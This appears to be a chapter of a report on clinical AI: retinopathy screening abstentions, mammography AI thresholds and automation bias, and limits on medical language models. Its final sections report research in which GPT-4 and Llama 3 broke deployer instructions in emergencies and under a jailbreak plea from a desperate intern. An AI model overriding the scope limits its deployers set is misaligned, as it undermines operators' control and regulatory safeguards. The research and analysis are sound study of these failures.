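Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes but only 200 retina specialists, and nurses could wait up to ten weeks for a specialist to read an eye photograph. Google's program, also for diabetic retinopathy, could in principle give a result within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses who used it at eleven Thai clinics.

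The program had learned from high-quality images and rejected any photograph below a set standard. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that it rejected more than a fifth of the images. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. A patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who couldn't easily take time off work or had no car. Some nurses thought the rejected photographs plainly showed healthy eyes, and they spent time retaking or editing them. Slow internet connections caused further delays. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten people in the first two hours.

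Rejecting a blurred photograph is sensible for one patient, just as asking for confirmation at a dark junction was sensible for one Waymo, but in both cases the caution created work for a small group of people. Thailand aimed to screen 2.7 million people a year, 60% of its patients with diabetes. If a fifth of them had needed to see a specialist because of a poor photograph, each of the 200 specialists would have had 2,700 extra appointments a year.

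During the study, Google's team changed the procedure so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records, and patients travelled only if the specialist thought it necessary (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). A person can often judge from a partly blurred picture whether a trip is worthwhile, much as a remote assistant can recognise an empty bag in the road.

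*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports on a trial of 7,651 Thai patients screened at clinics between December 2018 and March 2020. The program was 94.7% accurate in identifying sight-threatening retinopathy. Retina specialists checked every image, so the trial does not show how the program would have performed alone. Clinics referred 31.5% of the patients, some because of unreadable photographs or poor vision.

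### Results from ordinary clinics

IDx-DR has also abstained much more often in ordinary use than in its trial, where the rate was 3.9%. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (2024) reports that the program could not read the photographs of 209 of 1,350 patients, or 15%. Two specialists agreed with all 795 of its negative results, but they graded the same photographs, so they could not have found disease outside the frame.

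The highest figure comes from *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (2026), a study of 875 patients. Trained assistants could not get an image from 10.5% of them without eye drops, and the program could not analyse 26.1%. Sensitivity and specificity fell significantly when the researchers counted patients without a result. According to OwnYourAI, a software company that summarises the study, sensitivity for severe retinopathy was 94.4% among patients with readable photographs. If a quarter of the people with severe disease got no result and nobody followed them up, clinics would find about 71% of these cases.

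The study also found that a readable photograph was less likely with small pupils, cataracts, older age or swelling of the macula, which is one of the conditions the program is meant to detect. The patients without a result therefore probably have a higher than average risk of eye disease.

Eye drops and better photography would help produce readable images. In a study of diabetic eye screening reported by MDedge, 42.5% of photographs from primary care were unreadable, compared with 14.5% from specialty clinics. The specialty clinics used a trained eye photographer, while medical assistants took the pictures in primary care.

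Some patients can't meet the program's requirements, however good the photographer is. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) notes that IDx-DR needs two images of each eye, which is a problem for patients with only one eye. A competing program, RetCAD, accepts one to eight images per eye and can analyse a single eye. In that study, missing images prevented an IDx-DR analysis for 7.8% of patients and a RetCAD analysis for 5.7%.

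A correct diagnosis also doesn't help a patient who never sees the specialist. In *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, Galindez, Wang and colleagues reviewed the records of 225 LumineticsCore patients at a New Orleans hospital. They judged the program reliable, but 29.8% of the patients with positive results did not attend their eye appointment. At that rate, about 50 of the 167 people the program correctly detected in the example with 20% prevalence would not attend, twice as many as the program failed to detect.

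### Other diseases in the same photograph

"Not detected" refers only to diabetic retinopathy. The same photograph may show signs of glaucoma (damage to the optic nerve), macular degeneration or a tumour, but the program is not designed to report them. A specialist reading the image for retinopathy might notice them.

The trial gives a low estimate of how often this matters. The expert readers noted an enlarged hollow in the optic disc, a possible sign of glaucoma, in 11 of the 819 people, and deposits or thinning that can indicate macular degeneration in 26. The program flagged five of the 11 and 13 of the 26 as having retinopathy, so those patients would have seen a specialist anyway. Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of the six unflagged patients with the possible sign of glaucoma had the disease, but they stress that they did not design the trial to measure this.

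Ordinary screening programmes find many eye problems besides diabetic retinopathy. *Ocular biomarkers* (2024) cites earlier studies of diabetic screening by human readers, in which the rate of other conditions warranting referral ranged from 24% to 45%. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* (2019) cites a remote screening programme in which 44.2% of patients had an eye disease unrelated to diabetes. At a shelter in São Paulo, according to *Fundus camera and artificial intelligence for diabetic retinopathy screening* (2026), a specialist found no diabetic retinopathy in the readable eyes, but 70 of the 76 eyes had some other abnormality. Nearly a third had signs that could indicate glaucoma.

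These figures show that other eye disease is common among people who take these tests, but we can't use them to estimate how many would lose sight because a program didn't check for it. The São Paulo group was tiny and unusual, and the larger studies count anything from cataracts to the effects of high blood pressure. Many of these conditions progress slowly or have no urgent treatment.

A program that looks for only one disease can also mistake another disease for it. *AI in the Shadows* (2025) describes a test of a different program, Medios AI, on 98 cancer patients. The program flagged ten of them for diabetic retinopathy, but eight of the ten had leukaemia, which had caused similar bleeding in the retina. A referral would still have been useful to them, because a specialist could find the real cause. The mistake would be more serious if a doctor accepted the program's answer and adjusted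 the patient's diabetes treatment.

#### Does the test replace a full examination?

The FDA warns that patients should not rely on IDx-DR to detect any other disease and that people with diabetes still need screening for glaucoma. In its 2018 announcement, the agency also said that patients need complete eye examinations at ages 40 and 60. Digital Diagnostics likewise states on its *LumineticsCore* page that the test "does not replace a full eye exam".

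The same page advertises that the test "closes HEDIS care gap". HEDIS is a set of measures for rating American health plans, and one of them is whether members with diabetes have had an eye exam. A plan can therefore count a patient as examined even though nobody has checked for glaucoma, and the clinic has less reason to send a reminder. Researchers do not appear to have measured how many patients skip full examinations after a negative result, so this is a plausible risk rather than a known effect.

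The strongest reply is that many of these patients would otherwise not be examined at all. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it said that about half of people with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. A test during a routine appointment reaches some of them. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (2024) describes a randomised trial of IDx-DR in young people, whom the FDA authorisation does not cover. According to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026), every participant in the AI group completed screening, and more went on to follow-up care than in the comparison group.

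Evidence about who benefits is weaker. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) compares 393 patients referred to its eye institute by an AI test with 3,352 referred by doctors. African American patients made up 64.9% of the first group and 44.4% of the second. Johns Hopkins Medicine interprets this as a higher chance of referral for African American patients with AI. But everyone in the study had already come to the institute, so the difference could also arise if the clinics with the AI camera served more African American patients. One of the researchers, Abràmoff, is an investor in and director of Digital Diagnostics.

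Whether the test does good overall depends on how many people it reaches who would otherwise go unexamined, and how many have it instead of a full examination. Suppose that 20% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, the program detects 87% of them and 70% of those attend their appointment. If 100 people who would have had no examination take the test, about 12 with retinopathy will see a specialist. Suppose also that 25% of patients have another condition that only a full examination would find. If 100 people have the AI test instead of that examination, up to 25 of these conditions will go unnoticed. If all the conditions count equally, the clinic would have to reach about two new patients for each one who gave up a full examination for the benefits to match the losses. That seems achievable where half of patients currently go unexamined, but much less so where most already see an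 eye doctor.

### Changing an authorised program

The FDA authorises a device for an intended use, and the maker can't simply start selling it for another. The agency classed IDx-DR as moderate risk and required clinical evidence for the stated disease, operator training and warnings against using it to look for anything else. The rules also restrict hardware, and the rival program EyeArt has permission for three named cameras, according to the FDA. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) describes a new trial that Digital Diagnostics ran at eight clinics when it wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera that takes one picture per eye.

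Software changes can also require a new application. In 2018, IDx and the FDA agreed on a protocol defining which changes were large enough to need a new clearance. The FDA cleared a version with a new user interface for the same disease and camera (Innolitics, 2021). The review took 181 days, according to 510k Database, a site that republishes FDA records. Such reviews protect clinics from untested changes but delay improvements, such as a better quality check that would leave fewer patients without a result.

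A *predetermined change control plan* is meant to reduce that delay. The maker lists the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one, and the FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then release those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) traces the idea from an FDA proposal in 2019 through a law in 2022 to final guidance for AI devices in August 2025. IDx-DR's 2021 clearance included no such plan.

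For an eye program, a plan might allow engineers to retrain the quality check on photographs of older patients. It could require the new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 85% on a fixed set of images that they had not used for training. Adding glaucoma detection, however, would give the program a new intended use that needed its own clinical evidence.

A new version can meet a minimum score and still do worse than the old one for some patients. If the old version detects 870 of 1,000 cases and the new one detects 880, the new one may have gained 50 cases and missed 40 that the old one caught, perhaps mostly in one group of patients. Waymo's cars began to pass school buses after an update to how they predicted other road users' intentions, and retraining an eye program could have similar side effects. A good plan would therefore compare the two versions patient by patient as well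 as on average. This is especially important because IDx-DR's analysis runs on the company's own servers, so a faulty update could affect every clinic at once.

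## Mammography AI as a reader that does not tire

AI for breast screening usually works alongside radiologists, the doctors who read medical images, whereas IDx-DR makes a diagnosis without a doctor looking at the photograph. The screening software only looks for signs of cancer in mammograms (X-ray images of the breast), and it can't get tired or bored. The evidence is unusually good because a Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI.

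### Two readers for every woman

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* describes a Danish programme in which neither reader knows what the other decided, and a third radiologist settles any disagreement. Other programmes hold a consensus meeting instead. The work is repetitive. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* notes that a radiologist may read hundreds of images a week, most of them without any sign of cancer.

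A second reader helps only by making different mistakes from the first. If each misses 25% of cancers and their misses are independent, together they will miss only about 6%. If they overlook the same faint tumours, the second reader adds nothing. Real pairs fall in between. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that German screening found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016, despite double reading. Doctors call cancers found between screenings *interval cancers*.

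Radiologists differ considerably in how often they recall women for more tests. In *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012) examined four years of records from one English centre, where seven readers had each read at least 20,000 cases. The readers' recall rates ranged from 3.6% to 5.9%.

There is less evidence that readers get worse as the day goes on. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, which covers 360 readers and more than a million women, found that neither the cancer detection rate nor sensitivity changed over 200 women's mammograms read without a break. Backmann, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Does it matter for the radiologists’ performance*, analysed 2.9 million Norwegian readings and found that both correct and false alarms became less common later in a batch. Readers who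 feel tired can usually stop, so the longest sessions may come from people who were still alert.

Fatigue does seem to matter in other kinds of radiology. *Fatigue in radiology* describes trainees on shifts of more than ten hours, whose reports contained major discrepancies 2% of the time in the last two hours and 1% of the time earlier. But fatigue is a fairly small problem in breast screening, so AI has more to offer there if it notices things that radiologists miss even when they are rested.

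### How the Swedish trial used the score

The Swedish trial, MASAI, used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026) describes how Transpara scores a mammogram. The program searches four images, two of each breast, for tiny calcium deposits and soft-tissue lumps. Each suspicious region gets a score from 1 to 100, and the highest of these determines a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination.

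In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations that the AI scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The AI also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every examination without AI.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published in *The Lancet*. The group sizes below come from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the detection rates come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

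| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Of the cancers found at screening or before the next screening was due, radiologists with AI missed about 20% at screening, and radiologists without it missed 26%. The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031) and held across ages and breast densities. In both groups, about 15 of every 1,000 women without cancer had a false alarm.

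The 12% fall in interval cancers was not statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to show that AI was no more than 20% worse than double reading, and the result only just meets that standard. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or larger than about two centimetres (38 against 48), though differences of this size could be due to chance.

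By the rates in the table, screening found roughly 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours at the start, so most of the extra cancers would probably otherwise have gone undetected for at least two years. Finding them early is valuable if they would have been larger by the next screening. Some might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they didn't need. Later screening rounds would help to show how many there were of each.

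The reduction in workload is much clearer. Radiologists in the AI group did 44.2% fewer readings, or about 1.1 per woman instead of two, so little more than a tenth of the examinations had a second reader.

### A radiologist with AI

In MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram, so the 80.5% is the combined result of radiologists and the program. The radiologists had the program's help, knew its score, and spent a larger share of their time on suspicious cases. Any of these changes could have helped, and the trial had no group in which one radiologist worked without AI or the program worked alone.

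Other trials give some idea of what the program contributes. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, in which one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did. AI alone found 2% fewer, a difference well within the range of chance, so at least some of these programs clearly read mammograms well on their own. In South Korea, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. The review combines these trials with MASAI but advises against using the combined figure, because the trials addressed different questions.

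These results don't measure consistency. Each woman in MASAI received one score per screening, and nobody repeated the X-ray soon afterwards to see whether the score changed. A program could find many cancers on average and still give an individual woman a score that depends partly on chance.

### Five X-rays of the same lump

Alström and colleagues used a *phantom*, an artificial breast with realistic tissue, because it would be hard to justify exposing women to extra radiation merely to test a program. The phantom contained a lump about 16 mm across that radiologists considered highly suspicious. The researchers X-rayed the phantom five times at each of many machine settings, changing nothing between the five exposures, and ran the images through a later version of Transpara than the one used in MASAI.

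At typical clinical settings, the program found the lump every time, but its score for the region ranged from 33 to 56, with a mean of 42 and a standard deviation of 9. At about half that exposure, the scores ranged from 36 to 63. Alström and colleagues had expected the steadiest results near clinical settings, since the program was trained on clinical images.

A spread of this size matters most near a threshold. Suppose a clinic acts on any region scoring 45 or more, and a lump's scores follow a bell curve with the mean and standard deviation above. The clinic would then act on about 37% of X-rays of that lump, and two X-rays taken a minute apart would lead to different decisions nearly half the time. IDx-DR gave much more consistent answers when operators rephotographed the same eyes.

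This is poor stability, though not necessarily poor repeatability, since random noise made every image slightly different. The result comes from one phantom and one X-ray machine, and the phantom imitates only one of the four views that the program normally combines. Alström and colleagues don't know whether the program or their set-up caused the variation. The scores were also for a single region, and the 1-to-10 score that MASAI used to assign readers may vary less. Still, this is about as direct a test of consistency as anyone has made of this kind of program.

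### When the X-ray machine changes

An update to an X-ray machine can change an AI's scores even if the AI stays the same. Researchers saw this in mammograms taken in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, on five machines of the same model between 2016 and 2019. They later ran the images through Mia, a commercial program that had not previously been evaluated on that model. With the threshold its maker had set in advance, Mia would have recalled 48% of the women, compared with the 5% recalled by the screening service.

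The maker then calculated a threshold for the site, but four of the machines had received a software upgrade during those years. Mia would have recalled between 8% and 13% of women in a given month before the upgrade, and between 24% and 39% after it. The first human reader's recall rate hardly changed. Using a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software lowered Mia's recall rate to 13%. Mia then flagged 91% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 86% for the first reader.

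In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of problem with another program, ProFound AI, which scores each examination from 0 to 100. They ran it on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used three makes of machine. The threshold that best separated women with cancer from the rest was 23 for all the machines together, but 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips.

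| Machine | Median score | Women flagged, shared threshold | Cancers not flagged, shared threshold | Cancers not flagged, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 2 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 12 of 33 | 8 of 33 |

The cancers in the table are those that radiologists had found at screening. With the shared threshold, the program missed more than a third of those imaged on the Philips machine. Giving each machine its own threshold reduced the share of women flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% overall, but the program still missed about a quarter of the Philips cancers. Blum and colleagues suspect that it was trained on too few Philips images, though its maker has published little about the training data. The cancer counts are small, and the researchers chose the thresholds using the same images they tested them on, so the improvement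 may be overstated.

Every site in the study ran the same version of the program, but it did not behave consistently because the machines that supplied its images differed. A score of 20 was unremarkable on one machine and a warning sign on another.

The Swiss problem would also be harder to spot than the Scottish one. A clinic will notice within weeks if recalls triple, but if scores from one machine are too low, it sees only a month with fewer recalls, and the missed cancers appear over the next two years. The software's licence covered all three machines, and neither the screening programme nor its radiologists initially knew that the scores differed.

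Updates to the AI have similar effects, though they can be improvements. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian mammograms. The version used in MASAI gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, the share of these cancers read by only one person would fall from about 13% to 6.5%. Among interval cancers, the share with a top score stayed at about 45%. The newer version therefore seems better at recognising cancers that radiologists already find, but no better at recognising those they miss.

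### When radiologists follow a wrong suggestion

Because a radiologist makes the final decision, a wrong score does harm only if the radiologist accepts it. People often accept wrong suggestions from machines, a tendency called *automation bias*. It is closely related to the complacency of drivers who stopped watching the road with Autopilot on.

In a 2023 experiment (*Automation Bias in Mammography*), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

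| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of the suggestions, because the radiologists did not read the same mammograms without suggestions. If the 12 mammograms were harder than the others, accuracy would have been lower on them anyway.

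Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, avoided that problem. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a real program, Lunit. For the 14 cancers that the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze settled on fewer points per second when they read these cancers with AI.

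Surprisingly, the program's false alarms improved the readers' specificity, which rose from 21% to 39% on 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had marked. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram that suggests a possible reason. Without AI, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious on it. The program marked three areas but scored them only 10 to 35 out of 100, and just two readers then marked anything. A low score may reassure a radiologist even when the program has marked the area.

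A similar pattern appears in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, where AI support lowered sensitivity by 7%, raised specificity by 28% and cut reading time by 38%. These results seem to conflict with MASAI, in which radiologists with AI found more cancers. The likely explanation is that Taib and colleagues deliberately filled nearly half of their test with cases the program had misread, which are much rarer in a clinic.

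As a rough calculation, suppose that a program flags 85 of 100 cancers. Going by Taib and colleagues' figures, radiologists would find about 11 of the other 15 alone but only six with AI, a loss of five. The program makes up for this if it raises detection among the 85 by about six percentage points. In MASAI the gains were evidently larger than the losses, since the 80.5% already includes the effect of any automation bias among the radiologists. That may not hold for a program that misses more cancers, such as one reading images from an unfamiliar X-ray machine.

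#### Ways to reduce the effect

There are many proposals for reducing automation bias, but nobody appears to have shown in a trial that any of them works in breast screening. After the 2023 experiment, Dratsch said the team wanted to find ways of presenting AI output that encourage critical thinking, according to RSNA (2023), the radiology society that published the work. Research since then has mostly measured the bias again.

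Taib's team suggests lowering thresholds so that programs miss fewer cancers, since readers seem able to dismiss false alarms. But a lower threshold produces more marks, and AuntMinnie reports that median reading time rose from 25 seconds with no marks to 34 seconds with four or more. The extra reading time would use up some of the time that AI is meant to save.

In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane advises radiologists to form their own opinion before they look at the program's, and to record each disagreement. This advice is sensible and easy to follow. A clinic could hide the program's marks until the radiologist has entered a first opinion, while still using its score to decide how many people read the examination. Pesapane also recalls that American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection,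 before large studies failed to find the expected benefit.

Teaching radiologists to be more sceptical could also backfire. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes cancers that a program flagged but radiologists dismissed at arbitration, although the program had marked the right place in about half of them. Radiologists need to know when to trust the program, and a single score helps little with that. Readers in that study asked for more explanation of the program's output and for feedback on how cases turned out.

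### Women and images outside the intended use

Transpara is intended to aid a radiologist who is reading the same mammogram. Letting it clear women by itself would be a different use, and Blum and colleagues say that recalling women on a program's decision alone is not currently permissible, ethically or legally.

The programs are also designed for standard examinations. The Grampian evaluation left out women who had had a mastectomy, women with complex physical needs and examinations without the usual four images. The exclusions Mia's maker recommended covered 3.9% of examinations. ProFound AI can't compare a mammogram with the same woman's earlier ones, so a radiologist has to judge whether a shadow is new.

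Unsuitable images are more dangerous when the software scores them than when it gives no result. In the Swiss study, one site's machine was incompatible with ProFound AI until September 2023, and the researchers had to exclude all 4,256 of its examinations. The program failed to process another 485, about 2% of the remainder, because of missing images or technical faults. In these cases, as when the eye test abstains, the clinic at least knows that it has no result. The program accepted the Philips images, however, and returned ordinary-looking scores.

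When the AI gives no score, two radiologists can read the mammogram as they did before, which is a good fallback as long as the radiologists are still there. If a screening programme had cut its staff in line with MASAI's 44% saving, and an upgrade then made the AI unusable at every site, the remaining radiologists would immediately have almost 80% more readings to do. Most mammograms can wait a few days, unlike an ambulance stuck behind a stalled taxi, so a short outage should do little harm, but a long one would delay diagnoses for everyone in the queue.

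## Keeping a language model to one clinical task

A mammography program can only score mammograms, so nobody has to stop it from giving advice about chest pain. A *large language model*, however, generates text in response to almost any request, so a product that uses one to write up consultations could usually also suggest a diagnosis or a drug. Its maker has to limit it to one task, and how narrow the product is depends on how well those limits work.

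### Instructions, filters and labels

The easiest limit to set is an *instruction*, text that the developer puts before every conversation, such as "Answer only questions about this patient's insulin plan." Developers train models to follow instructions, but a model generates each reply from the whole conversation, and nothing in the software prevents a reply that breaks them. A frightened patient's message, a long exchange that drifts between subjects, or a *jailbreak* (a message designed to defeat the instructions) can lead to such a reply.

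A *filter* is a separate check on what the user types or what the model generates. It can block a question before it reaches the model, or delete a diagnosis before the patient reads it. But filters miss some out-of-scope messages and block some legitimate ones. Suppose users send 10,000 messages a day, of which 500 are outside the product's scope. A filter that blocks 95% of those 500 and 2% of the rest lets through 25 out-of-scope messages and blocks 190 legitimate ones. Making the filter stricter lets fewer out-of-scope messages through but blocks more legitimate ones.

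A *label* states the intended use and warns against other uses. It may change what people expect, but the software can still do everything it could before. Tesla's manual had the same weakness, because it restricted Autosteer to certain roads but the car did not check whether it was on one of them.

### Two products at a UK workshop

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, held a workshop on these limits on 5 February 2026. Clinicians, companies, academics, patient representatives and regulators discussed two products that use language models. The agency published a summary, *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, with a notice that it is not an MHRA policy position.

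TORTUS transcribes a consultation, picks out the clinically relevant parts and arranges them into notes and letters. Its maker has declared it a Class I medical device, the lowest of the UK's risk classes. It would probably move to a higher class if it went from recording what the doctor and patient said to helping decide what was wrong. If a patient mentions tiredness and heavy periods, a note that records both is documentation, but adding a single line such as "consider iron deficiency" begins to support a diagnosis, even if the doctor only wanted a summary.

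Software that only takes notes can still do harm. Participants said that a mistake about an allergy is worse than most other mistakes in a summary, and that deeper links to patients' records could make errors more severe. Doctors are supposed to check every note, but participants described a "reliance bias paradox", in which doctors stop checking because the notes have been accurate so far. Drivers using Autopilot stopped watching the road in much the same way.

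The other product is Nu, a health coach from the online healthcare provider Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool and not a medical device. Numan planned to have Nu explain customers' own blood test results. Participants thought Nu might reach the boundary between the two categories when it began interpreting an individual's medical data, or when Numan claimed that it could manage, diagnose or treat a condition. A general explanation of what iron does in the body would therefore be safely on the wellness side. "Your iron is low" is harder to classify, and participants wanted guidance on whether it differs from "you are anaemic".

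Whether advice counts as medical depends on its context as well as its wording. Participants thought that telling someone to walk 10,000 steps a day was lifestyle advice for most people, but might be medical advice for a patient taking obesity drugs.

#### Why a disclaimer is not enough

Participants thought that adding "Not a substitute for a doctor's advice" does not stop a product from being a medical device if it tells users they have a disease. They wanted its classification to depend on what it does and the risks it poses. At present, a product's medical purpose depends on what the manufacturer states in its labelling, instructions and promotional material. That works for an eye test, which does what its maker designed it to do, but less well for a language model, whose output may differ from what its maker intended.

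Participants were more lenient about "You may have this disease", because it leaves the decision to the user. This seems too generous, since a worried person may act on either sentence. The MHRA also accepts, in its explanation of the existing rules, that an indicative diagnosis may count as a direct one when the user is not a professional.

#### When strict limits drive people away

Participants recommended technical limits, such as restricting answers to predefined subjects, switching off diagnostic output and advising users to seek professional help after a high-risk message. They also recognised a drawback. If Nu will not discuss a worrying blood result, the customer can paste it into a general chatbot that has no such restriction and that no regulator has checked for this use. The stricter product is therefore safer only for customers who stay with it.

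People clearly want such advice. A 2026 review, *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the public increasingly uses general-purpose models for clinical decisions, even though the models carry statements telling people not to. The patient-safety organisation ECRI ranked chatbot misuse first among its health technology hazards for 2026, according to eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots*. Neither source shows how many people would abandon a regulated product because of its limits, so the size of this effect is unknown.

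The participants proposed that unregulated models stop giving medical advice. Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, similarly want the FDA to intervene over ChatGPT Health, which they consider an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms. Such a restriction would remove the incentive to switch, but it would also take information away from people who can't easily see a doctor.

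### What two models did when told the rules

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested how well instructions work on their own, using the US legal boundary between medical devices and other software. Software that gives health professionals general information, with reasons they can check, is not necessarily a medical device. It becomes one if it gives a specific directive about diagnosis or treatment, or guides decisions in an emergency.

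Their preprint, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024), describes the experiment. It used the May 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3, and each conversation went as follows:

1. A prompt told the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, without FDA authorisation. It could support a professional's judgement but not replace or direct it. Giving a specific diagnosis or treatment would break the rules, above all in a severe, urgent illness.
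2. The researchers asked for advice about preventive care.
3. They asked for help with an emergency, which was a cardiac arrest, sepsis, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), a stroke or an opioid overdose.
4. They tried a jailbreak in which a desperate intern begged for help.

They ran each of the five scenarios five times, so every percentage below represents 25 responses.

| Request | GPT-4 broke the rules | Llama 3 broke the rules |
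|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea | 80% | 36% |

The emergency alone got the models to break the rules more often than the jailbreak did. A developer who tested only the preventive-care questions would have found perfect compliance, although 25 compliant responses are also compatible with a failure rate of up to about 11%.

Llama 3's results also suggest that a filter can act too late. In some of the preventive-care runs, the model began to display device-like advice, then quickly replaced it with an apology for being unable to help. The researchers counted these final responses as compliant, but a user could have read part of the advice before it disappeared.

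#### Was breaking the rules harmful?

Weissman and colleagues judged all of the advice to be clinically appropriate. Much of it was what any bystander should do, such as calling the emergency services or giving naloxone, a drug that reverses an opioid overdose. A model that withheld this advice to stay within its scope could have let a patient die. A test that measures only whether a model stays within its scope can therefore reward an answer that endangers the patient.

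However, the preprint lists "give aspirin" as Llama 3's advice for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin does not treat anaphylaxis or opioid overdose, and it can make a stroke worse if the cause is bleeding in the brain. Unless the list contains a mistake, some of the advice was inappropriate.

The rates are a poor guide to current products. The models are more than two years old, and the researchers apparently typed the rules into ordinary chat windows, whereas a commercial product would normally add filters and give its instructions higher priority than the user's messages. The experiment still shows that a model can follow a rule in routine conversations but break it in the situation the rule most explicitly covers.

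### The same question, asked again

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Weissman and colleagues' results show that this randomness can also affect whether a model stays within its scope. Llama 3 began to give device-like advice in one of five identical preventive-care runs for family medicine and in three of five for psychiatry. In the emergency scenarios, it broke the rules in 13 of 25 responses. Each scenario was run five times, and 13 is not a multiple of five, so the model must have followed the rules in some runs and broken them in others for at least one scenario.

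This makes a single successful test weak evidence. Suppose a model leaves its scope in 2% of runs of a particular conversation. A tester who runs the conversation five times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the problem, and would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance. In a service with 1,000 such conversations a month, the problem would occur about 20 times a month.

Developers can remove most of the randomness by making the model always choose the likeliest next word. The same message would then nearly always get the same reply, but a patient who writes "my chest feels tight" might still get a different reply from one who writes "I have chest pain." Some variation can be useful, because a product could generate several answers and pass the question to a person if they conflict, although this would not catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

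### Leaving the dose to fixed rules

A maker can also design a product so that the language model never makes the important decision. UpDoc, which helps American adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, appears to work this way. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "conversation service" and a separate "clinical service":

- The doctor enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rule for adjusting the dose.
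- The patient reports glucose readings and symptoms by voice or text, or a connected meter sends the readings.
- The software calculates the next insulin instruction from the doctor's settings.

The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, on the condition that the dosing logic stays *deterministic*, meaning the same inputs always produce the same dose.

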